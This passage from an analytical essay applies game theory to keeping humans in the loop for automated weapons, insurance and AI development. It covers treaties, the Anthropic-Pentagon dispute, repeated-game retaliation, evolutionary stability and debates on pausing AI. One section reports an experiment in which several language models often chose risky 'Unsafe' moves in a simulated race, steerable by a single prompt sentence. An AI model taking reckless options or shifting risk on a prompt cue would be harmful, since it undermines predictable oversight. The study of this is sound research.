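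Nation A's stricter standards were a disadvantage with or without the cap. Nation B won in runs where A needed more operators than B, and A won races only where it could buy systems faster. Even when both nations hindered each other, B's few victories came where A needed especially many operators. Wilmes and van Waas conclude that a nation in A's position might have to reconsider its standards if they seriously hold it back, after weighing the effect on its reputation.

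The simulation models human control as an expense for staff and training, and A's officers never slow down a decision. The result therefore shows that expensive control can leave a nation with a smaller fleet, but it does not show whether an army that waits for approval loses battles.

The simulation also cannot show whether a nation would gain by automating alone, because the cap always applies to both nations and both always comply. The runs therefore compare mutual restraint with no agreement. This helps compare R with P but leaves T and S unknown. Even the comparison of R with P is incomplete. One nation's win is the other's loss, so a cap can benefit both only by saving money or preventing harm, and the simulation covers only the money.

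The main harm the model leaves out is war. The two nations build weapons for 30 years and never use them, so no drone misfires and no false alarm escalates. The model also leaves out diplomacy, trade, alliances and other countries, and assumes that economic growth and AI progress continue whatever happens. It attaches no penalty to the mutual hindrance that ends all races, although real-world examples of such hindrance include the assassination of scientists. Wilmes and van Waas acknowledge that the consequences could outweigh the benefits.

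They also find that arms races are more likely when the nations react quickly to each other's purchases, and suggest that a third party could ease tensions so that both respond more slowly. Neither side would have to give up a weapon or admit inspectors.

### States with insecure nuclear forces

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to retaliate after an enemy strikes first, which strategists call a second-strike capability. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that a state is more likely to automate parts of its nuclear forces the less it trusts this capability. If its leaders expect to die in the first minutes of a war, a system that retaliates without them may seem worth the risk of an accident. In his 2026 article, Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be more tempted to automate.

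The Soviet Union built Perimeter partly on this logic. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. It would have bypassed the national leadership but kept some humans involved. Historians disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed.

An insecure state gains this protection even if its rival keeps human approval, because the rival's officers can also order a first strike. In the earlier formulas, the protection raises n, the state's own net gain from automating, and so raises both T − R and P − S. Suppose two states face the stag hunt in the table above, with a = 5% and k = 50%, but one is insecure and automatic retaliation is worth an extra 4 to it. Its T − R becomes +3.5 and its P − S becomes +6.5, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. The secure state is still in a stag hunt,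 but it automates too because it knows its rival will. The secure state ends up with −10 and the insecure one with −6, whereas each would have had 0 if both had kept human approval.

More trust would not help, because the insecure state would automate even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. But mutual restraint would become an equilibrium again if the extra value of automatic retaliation fell below 0.5. The secure state could therefore benefit from letting its rival acquire more missiles or harder-to-find launchers. Horowitz mentions in a footnote that larger arsenals or better launch vehicles might reduce the need for more dangerous uses of AI. The secure state would have to give up any hope of disarming its rival in a first strike, which some of its planners may value highly.

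A state can also push a rival towards automation without automating its own weapons. If it uses AI to track the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the rival may fear losing them all at once. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will soon work well enough, since launchers move before missiles arrive and the oceans are hard to monitor, but a government may act on this fear long before the technology works.

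The type of government may also matter. Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may favor weapons that a few loyalists can operate from a central post. Fewer people could then refuse an order, which helps a ruler who fears a coup, whatever foreign rivals do. These weapons need not be fully automated, because the loyalists may still approve each strike.

### The adversary's officers and the UN talks

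Each side gains more from its adversary keeping human approval than from keeping it itself. In the stag hunt with a = 5%, an army that keeps human approval gets a payoff of 0 if its rival does the same and −12.5 if the rival automates. Its own choice changes its payoff by only 0.5 or 2.5, depending on what the rival does. Americans had as much reason as Soviet citizens to be grateful that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, doubted his computer in 1983.

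A state could therefore demand that its adversary keep its weapons under human control, and offer to do the same in return. The argument doesn't depend on shared ethics, so it may persuade officials who regard restraint as a concession. But the demand is as weak a signal as a promise, since even a state that plans to automate would make it. If the rival is in a prisoner's dilemma, the exchange also needs some way to detect and punish violations.

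Horowitz proposes more modest steps that fit this approach, including agreements on human involvement in early warning. He also suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Officers would then be more likely to recognise when the other side's drone had fired by mistake. In the model this raises k, and at an error rate of 8% the stag hunt turns back into harmony once officers catch more than a quarter of mistakes.

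Negotiations on a general rule have moved slowly. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. Opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers such weapons.

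The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Support for binding rules is nonetheless broad. Stop Killer Robots puts the number of supporting states at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), though JURIST describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or open to negotiating one.

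The United States and Russia rejected a mandate to negotiate in Geneva, not an enforceable limit, so the result does not show that they are in a deadlock. It shows even less about most states, because a single objection can block a mandate under the consensus rule. The 98 could write their own treaty elsewhere, but the major military powers would still face the same payoffs with each other unless the treaty changed what they gain or lose by automating.

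### One supplier's refusal

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, and a company can refuse to supply it for weapons that fire without human approval. The Next Web reports that Anthropic won a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025 and insisted on excluding two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department refused to accept these exclusions.

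Anthropic soon lost the advantage that had made it seem hard to replace. In February 2026, its model Claude was the only one available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), although models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were already in use in unclassified ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports that OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. By May, eight companies had agreed to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026).

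In March the department also punished the refusal by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded the company from military contracts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars, many times the value of the original contract.

Unlike an army, a supplier does not decide whether an officer approves each strike. Its refusal to sell keeps officers in the loop only if the buyer cannot get the same capability elsewhere. Suppose three other companies could supply it, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse is only 51%, so the buyer finds a willing supplier almost half the time.

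In a simple example, a buyer offers two suppliers a contract without exclusions, worth 4, which they share if both accept. Each supplier values standing by its principles at 1, and would gain a further 4 if neither supplied autonomous weapons. Each therefore receives 5 if both refuse (R), 4 if it alone accepts (T), 2 if both accept (P) and 1 if it alone refuses (S). This is a stag hunt, and a supplier needs to be at least 50% confident that the other will refuse before refusing is its better choice. If the buyer also imposes a penalty of 4 on a supplier that refuses alone, S falls to −3 and the confidence needed rises to 83%. The example assumes that the buyer would not penalise both suppliers, since it needs at least one of them.

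The penalty has the opposite effect to the automation tax discussed earlier, because it makes restraint more expensive. Other suppliers can see it, so a company that would have refused alongside Anthropic in January 2026 had a stronger reason to accept by April, even if its view of autonomous weapons had not changed.

The courts have so far disagreed about whether the penalty is legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that a company openly enforcing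 its own limits is not the kind of risk for which the law allows blacklisting. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court is likely to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Both sides describe their position as a matter of reliability. The department fears that a restricted model might shut down during an operation, while Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In the model of speed and accidents, Anthropic is arguing that *a* is still high. That argument would weaken as the software improved, so Anthropic's refusal may be temporary even without pressure from the department.

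OpenAI's terms may be closer to Anthropic's than the dispute suggests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement requires "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). But a commander can be responsible for a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets without human approval, which counts as full automation under the definition used here. A contract for all lawful uses does not rule this out either, unless the law requires a human to approve each strike.

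## Repeated play, retaliation and penalties

In the games so far, each side chooses only once, but real rivals can revise their choices. An army that keeps officers in the loop this year can drop them next year, and an insurer can bring back the managers who used to sign off on rejected claims. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because an actor that automates today may lead its rival to do the same later.

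Suppose two sides play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (R = 4, S = −1, T = 6, P = 2) repeatedly, with no fixed end. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an actor puts on the next round compared with the current one. It reflects both the actor's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If an insurer has a 5% chance of leaving the market each quarter and values next quarter's money at 98% of this quarter's, its δ is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93.

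The harshest threat is permanent retaliation: restrain until the rival automates, then automate for ever. An actor that faces this threat gets R in every round if it restrains, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it automates, it gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example this is 2/4, or 0.5. The threat is credible because once both sides automate, neither gains by being the only one to return to human approval. In the layoff example, where firms replace workers, ten firms would need a similar weight of 0.165/0.315, or 0.52, provided the other nine all noticed a breach and retaliated.

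Even if the condition holds, two sides that expect each other to automate will still do so. Restraint also requires each side to trust that the other is playing the same strategy. The table compares total payoffs over all rounds for an actor that shows restraint under the threat of permanent retaliation and one that always automates.

| δ | Both restrain | Automates against a retaliator | Both automate | Retaliator against an automator | Confidence needed |
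|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | No level is enough |
| 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 16% |

Above 0.5, the choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt. As future rounds matter more, each side needs less confidence that its rival will cooperate, because trusting a rival that defects causes a loss in only one round, while the gains from mutual cooperation continue.

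The threat of retaliation stops working if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish automation in the final round, so both sides automate then. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, automating in the round before brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A treaty on human approval that expires on a fixed date, with no prospect of renewal, has this weakness from the day it takes effect.

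### Conditional restraint and mistakes

Under permanent retaliation, a single misunderstanding ends restraint for good. If each round carries a 2% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has automated, restraint lasts 50 rounds on average.

Under conditional restraint, which is more forgiving, an actor restrains first and then does whatever its rival did last. The rival still profits from automating for ever only if δ is below 0.5. If it instead automates once and then restrains during one round of retaliation, it gets T and then S instead of R twice. This is profitable only if δ is below (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.4 here, so the threshold for sustaining restraint remains 0.5.

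Mistakes still do damage. Suppose a faulty drone fires without permission, and the other army concludes that its rival has dropped human approval. If both practise conditional restraint, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns automating and average 2.5 per round instead of 4. At δ = 0.8, retaliating and setting off this alternation is worth 14.4 to the army that thinks it has been wronged, while overlooking the incident is worth 20. But a rival that knows this may be tempted to fake a few faults.

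The side at fault can partly repair this by accepting one round of retaliation without answering it. It gets −1 in that round and 4 in the next. If it instead automates again and accepts the retaliation a round later, it gets 2 and then −1. Accepting at once is better when δ is at least 0.6, which is somewhat higher than the δ needed to sustain restraint. The repair also requires both armies to agree on which of them was at fault.

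Retaliation in kind has another drawback when cooperating means requiring human approval. An army retaliates by taking its own officers out of the loop, which exposes civilians on both sides to its software's errors. A state might prefer to respond with sanctions, which leave its own safeguards in place.

### Late detection and decisive leads

The condition assumes that a rival notices automation after one round. If automation goes unseen for k rounds, the automator collects T in all of them before P begins, and the condition becomes

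δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With k = 3, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. With k = 12, it must be at least about 0.94. An actor with a δ of 0.9 can be deterred only if its rival would notice within six rounds. This is a serious obstacle for limits on weapon autonomy, which are hard to inspect.

A decisive first advantage is worse than a delay because it ends the game. Retaliation deters only if the victim is still able to retaliate. Let d be the chance that automating alone gives an actor a permanent lead, in which case it keeps getting T for ever. Otherwise its rival retaliates and it gets P. Restraint then requires

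δ(1 − d) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

An actor with a δ of 0.9 breaks the truce if d is above 44%. Once d reaches 50%, the actor breaks it however much weight it gives the future. Patience can even strengthen the incentive to break the truce. If the lead is certain, the actor compares 6 per round for ever from breaking the truce with 4 per round for ever from keeping it, and the more it cares about later rounds, the more that difference matters.

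Repetition therefore offers little support for restraint in a race to build superintelligence if the first to succeed can disarm everyone else. In most decisions about human approval, though, a player can still respond after a rival defects. An insurer whose competitor drops its managers from approvals is still in business next quarter, and an army can usually respond too.

### What a penalty changes

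A regulator or treaty body can punish automation without anyone else having to automate. Suppose it penalises every player that automates, whether or not the rival has. The expected penalty F is the size of the penalty times the chance of detection, and it lowers both T and P. Automating alone is no longer worthwhile when F exceeds T − R, which is 2, nor is matching an automated rival when F exceeds P − S, which is 3.

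With a penalty of 10, the chance of detection decides the game:

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Stag hunt |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | −2 | Harmony: restraint is dominant |

An expected penalty F between 2 and 3 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, so the actors still need some trust in each other. In this example, the confidence each side needs in the other is 3 − F. Raising the detection rate from 21% to 29% lowers it from 90% to 10%, so small improvements in inspection have a large effect in this range. Below this range, improvements seem to have no effect, and a government that gave up at 15% might wrongly conclude that inspections don't work.

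False accusations weaken a penalty, because an actor that may be punished anyway has less reason to show restraint. If inspectors catch 40% of automators but also accuse 15% of those that show restraint, the penalty of 10 changes the two payoff differences by only 2.5, and restraint is no longer dominant. A higher penalty can make up for poor detection, but only to a limit, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If a regulator can extract at most 5, it has to catch more than 60% of automators to make restraint dominant. A tax on automation changes the same two payoff differences.

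A penalty too small to deter automation in a one-shot game still helps when the game repeats. If an automator faces an expected penalty of 1 in every round, the weight players must place on future payoffs for permanent retaliation to deter automation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With a three-round delay in retaliation, it falls from 0.79 to 0.63. This matters most between states, because they have no regulator above them and can rarely impose penalties large enough to deter automation on their own.

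### How people played a repeated race

These conditions assume actors who calculate their payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their experiment concerns unsafe technology development and has no human approver, but the choice is similar. Each player picks a faster option that brings risk or a slower one that doesn't, while a rival chooses at the same time.

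Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so cooperation could not unravel backward from a known last round.

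In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got half of that each. Winners and tied players then risked losing everything they had earned in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their round payments and faced no risk of a setback.

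A single round is a deadlock, since both players get a higher payoff when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe. The prize and the setback change that. The table gives expected payoffs for a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, if each player makes the same choice every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe (R) | Unsafe alone (T) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game |
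|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group. This strategy is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Such a small breach can be unprofitable only if the rival responds to it.

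Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not.

They added the 10% group afterwards, when a revised model suggested that differences would show up at lower risk. Unsafe choices were more common in that group, at 64%. However, they recruited the groups at different times and from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The level of risk had no clear effect in the main regressions, which control for nationality and cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

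The rival's behaviour did predict Unsafe choices, although Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In a regression that includes both players' last moves and their positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows each pair its own overall tendency to play Unsafe. For a participant who had just played Safe, the odds were then only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to play Unsafe from the start.

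The evidence that people take more risk when they are behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe choice, but this was significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first move. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of an Unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as one move causing the next.

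They also built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. Under strong pressure towards strategies with higher payoffs, always Unsafe does best at 10% risk, starting Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying does best at 90%. In a reconstruction by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the predicted rate of Unsafe play falls from 98% at 60% risk to 2% at 90%. The real participants' rate didn't change between those two levels. The model comes close to their behaviour only when the pressure is weak and strategies often change at random.

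People tend to respond to a visible breach with one of their own. For human approval, this can protect restraint, but it also means that one unapproved strike may lead to others. The experiment's numbers don't apply to these cases. Participants learned of every breach at once, whereas an army might need years to discover that its rival has dropped human approval. An Unsafe move also gave a lead that lasted for the rest of the race, while an insurer that drops its managers for a quarter and then rehires them may keep no advantage. Finally, setbacks harmed only the participants who had taken the risk.

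### Language models in the same race

An actor that automates fully may also let software decide whether to retaliate. Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues ran the same race with language models in August 2026. Their exploratory study is also about unsafe development.

In the first five rounds, the seven models differed far more than the human groups had. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

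The models also differed in what they responded to. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model for each population to predict its next move, and measured how heavily the predictions relied on each feature of the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, where the gap between the players mattered most. Claude Opus 5's 43% reflected the risk level rather than a reaction to its rival. It chose Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk, and because it was playing against a copy of itself, its rival's last move revealed the risk level. This pattern was close to the one the human participants had failed to follow, and it would be a poor example of conditional restraint.

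A sentence in the prompt could affect a model's choices more than anything else. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also uncertain how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a smaller model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The newer models may do much better.

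Retaliation deters only if a rival can predict it. A state that lets software answer an attack could change its retaliation policy by switching suppliers or rewriting a prompt, perhaps without realising it, and its rival would have no way of knowing. Requiring an officer to approve the response makes the policy depend less on such changes, though officers can be hard to predict too.

### Alexander and Irving on unilateral pauses

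An organisation practising conditional restraint has to notice what its rival has done, decide what it means and act on that judgement. The central question in a November 2026 dispute about pausing AI development was whether companies can do this. Only the structure of the argument applies here, because a pause is different from human approval.

On a weekend in September, the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) describes their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage.

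The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises the view that companies worried about AI must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", whatever their rivals do and with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Alexander prefers a global pause. If that fails, he thinks the most safety-minded companies should agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, and use the time for safety research on very advanced models. Companies that have already dropped out of the race cannot do this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that the two plans conflict less than they seem to, and that moderate versions of unilateral stopping probably help with both.

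Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander has picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could pause first, move its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and resume training if the others did not follow. This is close to conditional restraint, except that the company starts from a race already under way, so it makes the first concession.

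The earlier payoffs show the value of making a pause conditional on the rival pausing too. Suppose both companies are racing and get 2 per round, and δ is 0.9. If one of them pauses, its payoff falls by 3 to −1 in the first round. If the rival pauses in the next round, both get 4 per round from then on. If the rival keeps racing, a company with a conditional pause resumes racing and gets 2 per round again, while one with an unconditional pause keeps getting −1.

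| Pause | Chance of being followed that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Conditional, rival responds after one round | 17% |
| Conditional, rival responds after three rounds | 56% |
| Unconditional, rival responds after one round | 67% |
| Unconditional, rival responds after three rounds | 82% |

A company that expected a 30% chance of being followed should therefore reject the pause that Alexander criticises and accept the one that Irving defends, if its rival could respond quickly. A slower response would remove most of the difference between the two cases, and so would a lasting loss of ground. If the company could never fully catch up after a failed pause and got 1 per round instead of 2, it would need a 44% chance of being followed even with a quick response. This is the best argument for Alexander's caution, because a leading company could lose its lead by pausing.

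Irving also argues that the game theory is less simple than Alexander makes it. In Irving's view, getting companies to agree to a conditional pause is not strictly easier than getting them to pause, because they would have to promise to act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence", which companies seldom do. In the formulas, a rival either restrains or automates, but a real board would have to decide whether a competitor that delayed one model, hired more safety researchers and kept buying chips counted as following.

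Irving's proposal makes that judgement harder because the company defines the pause in its own terms. This suits its internal organisation and makes the pause easier to begin, but a competitor that uses a different definition may not recognise the pause, or may claim to have matched it with something much weaker. Irving expects the company to adapt its definition over time to fit better with what others do. Even the milder idea of slowing down has this problem. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it.

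Keeping the staff, on the other hand, makes the condition more credible, because a company that had dismissed its researchers could not resume training quickly, and its rivals would know it. It is harder to know whether a company would resume at all, since its leaders would have to restart training they had publicly called too dangerous, on the grounds that a competitor hadn't stopped.

The two sides agree on more than their posts' titles suggest. In a later reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeats that a mutual pause among governments and others comes first, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. They still disagree mainly about whether someone should stop before the others have agreed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that a state pause as soon as possible, before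 any agreement, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race.

Human approval would be easier to define than a pause. Whether a person approved a strike before the weapon fired is a fairly clear question, at least if both sides have agreed on what counts as a strike. But evidence of approval would be much harder to get, because it may exist only in logs kept by the army that fired.

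## Evolutionarily stable strategy: when restraint withstands a few automators

When an insurer has dozens of competitors, its managers may copy whichever one is doing well instead of working out payoffs to decide whether to keep human approval. Investors also move money towards profitable firms, and customers switch to cheap or reliable ones. A policy therefore spreads when it does better than average. Evolutionary game theory studies this process by tracking how the share of a population that follows each strategy changes over time. Its players do not have to reason about each other.

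The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) to explain why animals of the same species rarely injure each other seriously when they fight. Their explanation relied on a "retaliator" strategy, in which an animal fights harmlessly unless its opponent turns dangerous. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) trace this idea to Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well.

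### Two conditions for stability

Suppose nearly everyone in a large population follows strategy s, and a few members try an alternative s′. Members meet in random pairs, and u(a, b) is again the payoff from playing a against b. Strategy s is an ESS if it meets two conditions for every alternative s′:

1. u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s), so the newcomers do no better against the majority than the majority does against itself.
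2. If the two sides of the first condition are equal, u(s, s′) > u(s′, s′), so the majority does better against the newcomers than they do against each other.

The first condition is the Nash equilibrium test. The second deals with newcomers that do exactly as well as the majority and could otherwise spread by chance.

Restraint is therefore stable against automators if R > T, or if R = T and S > P. It is not stable in a prisoner's dilemma, because T is greater than R and a lone automator does better than everyone around it. It is stable in a stag hunt, where R is greater than T. Full automation is stable in both games, because P is greater than S. In chicken, neither pure strategy is stable.

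### How automation spreads

These conditions cover only a small share of newcomers. The replicator equation, which Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, use as their starting point, describes what happens at any share. Let x be the share of automators. A restrainer then gets (1 − x)R + xS on average, an automator gets (1 − x)T + xP, and the share of automators changes at the rate

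dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − x)(T − R) + x(P − S)].

The expression in square brackets is the automators' advantage over restrainers. Change is fastest when both groups are large, because there are many automators to copy and many restrainers left to convert. Change stops when one group has disappeared or when both do equally well.

In a stag hunt, the two groups do equally well at the invasion barrier,

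x* = (R − T)/[(R − T) + (P − S)].

With R = 4, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 2, the barrier is 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter. Automators decline if they make up less than a quarter of the population and take over if they make up more.

A simple rule of imitation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each firm in a large industry compares itself every quarter with another firm chosen at random. If the other firm's strategy currently has a higher average payoff, the first firm switches to it with a probability of 25% for each point of difference in average payoff.

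| Game | Automators at the start | After 5 quarters | After 10 quarters | After 15 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Stag hunt | 30% | 38% | 65% | 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1% | 7% | 47% | 99% |
| Chicken | 1% | 7% | 29% | 52% |

With 10% automators in the stag hunt, restrainers average 3.5 and automators 2.9, so firms go back to human approval. With 30%, restrainers average 2.5 and automators 2.7. This lead is small, and the automators' share rises by only six percentage points in the first year. But each firm that switches makes restraint less profitable for the rest, and the lead grows to 3 by the end. Although each firm switches to the strategy that is doing better at the time, the industry's average payoff falls from 2.56 to 2.

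In chicken, with T = 6 and P = −2, automators do better than restrainers while automators are rare and worse once they are common, so the population settles at two thirds automated. The fraction is the same as in the two-player game, but no firm has to randomise. Restrainers and automators both average 0.67, far below the 4 each would get if everyone showed restraint.

A temporary intervention therefore has different effects in the two games. If a regulator makes half the automators in the chicken population bring back human approval for a year and then withdraws, the automated share drifts back to two thirds. In a fully automated stag hunt, the effect lasts if the intervention brings the automated share below a quarter. The example based on Banerjee and Wang's model has a barrier of 40%, so the government could end its payments once more than 60% of firms had teams of specialists again.

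In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) applies similar ideas to people who either check an AI's output or accept it unchecked. Hila predicts a "delegation lock-in", in which careful users stop checking because it puts them at a disadvantage once most others have stopped. Hila calls the game a prisoner's dilemma, but if careful users stop only after a majority has, it is closer to a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma one person stopping would be enough to start the spread. Hila also describes a mixed outcome in which a minority keeps checking, much like the remaining third in chicken. The paper does not calculate a barrier for either case.

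The replicator equation assumes that strategies spread according to their average payoffs, which may fail when automation's main harm is a rare disaster. Suppose an automator facing restrained rivals earns 5 each year but has a 2% annual chance of losing 100, which averages to the payoff T = 3. With ten automators, more than four years in five pass without any disaster. In those years, a firm that looks only at recent results sees automators earning 5 while restrainers earn 4 among themselves. It will copy the automators, although restraint earns more in the long run. An insurer or regulator could correct this mistake by spreading the expected loss over every year, for example by charging automators an annual premium of 2.

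### Small populations and the one-third rule

In an industry with ten firms, automation can pass the barrier by chance. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, model a population of fixed size N. At each step, one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a member chosen at random. For firms, this means one adopts another's policy. Fitness is 1 − w plus w times the member's average payoff from the game, so when w is small, chance affects the outcome far more than payoffs do.

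If payoffs made no difference at all, a single automator would eventually take over the whole population with a probability of 1/N, because each member's policy would be equally likely to win. Nowak and colleagues say that selection favours automation if the probability is higher than this. They prove that in a large population with weak selection, it does so whenever the invasion barrier is below one third. In the notation used here, the condition is

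2(T − R) + (P − S) > 0.

In the stag hunt this gives −2 + 3 = 1. Selection therefore favours a takeover by automators even though restraint is an ESS.

The fraction one third comes from averaging the automators' advantage over the course of an invasion. To take over the population from a single firm, automators must pass through every share. When selection is weak, their advantage at share x counts in proportion to 1 − x, because invasions, including those that later fail, pass through low shares more often. The average share under these weights is one third, and because the advantage changes linearly with x, its weighted average equals its value at one third. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) states the rule as a test of whether the newcomers do better than average at that share. In the stag hunt, automators pass this test, earning 2.67 against the restrainers'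 2.33.

"Favours" is a weak word here, as the exact probabilities for the same stag hunt with w = 0.1 show.

| Firms | Chance of takeover if payoffs made no difference | Chance of takeover by one automator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 1% | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | less than one in a million |

Even among ten firms, a lone automator fails 87% of the time. But if ten firms try automation one after another, each after the last attempt has died out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%. A lone restrainer among nine automators takes over only 3.9% of the time. If restrainers rarely tried automation, and automators tried restraint equally rarely, the industry would be fully automated about three quarters of the time.

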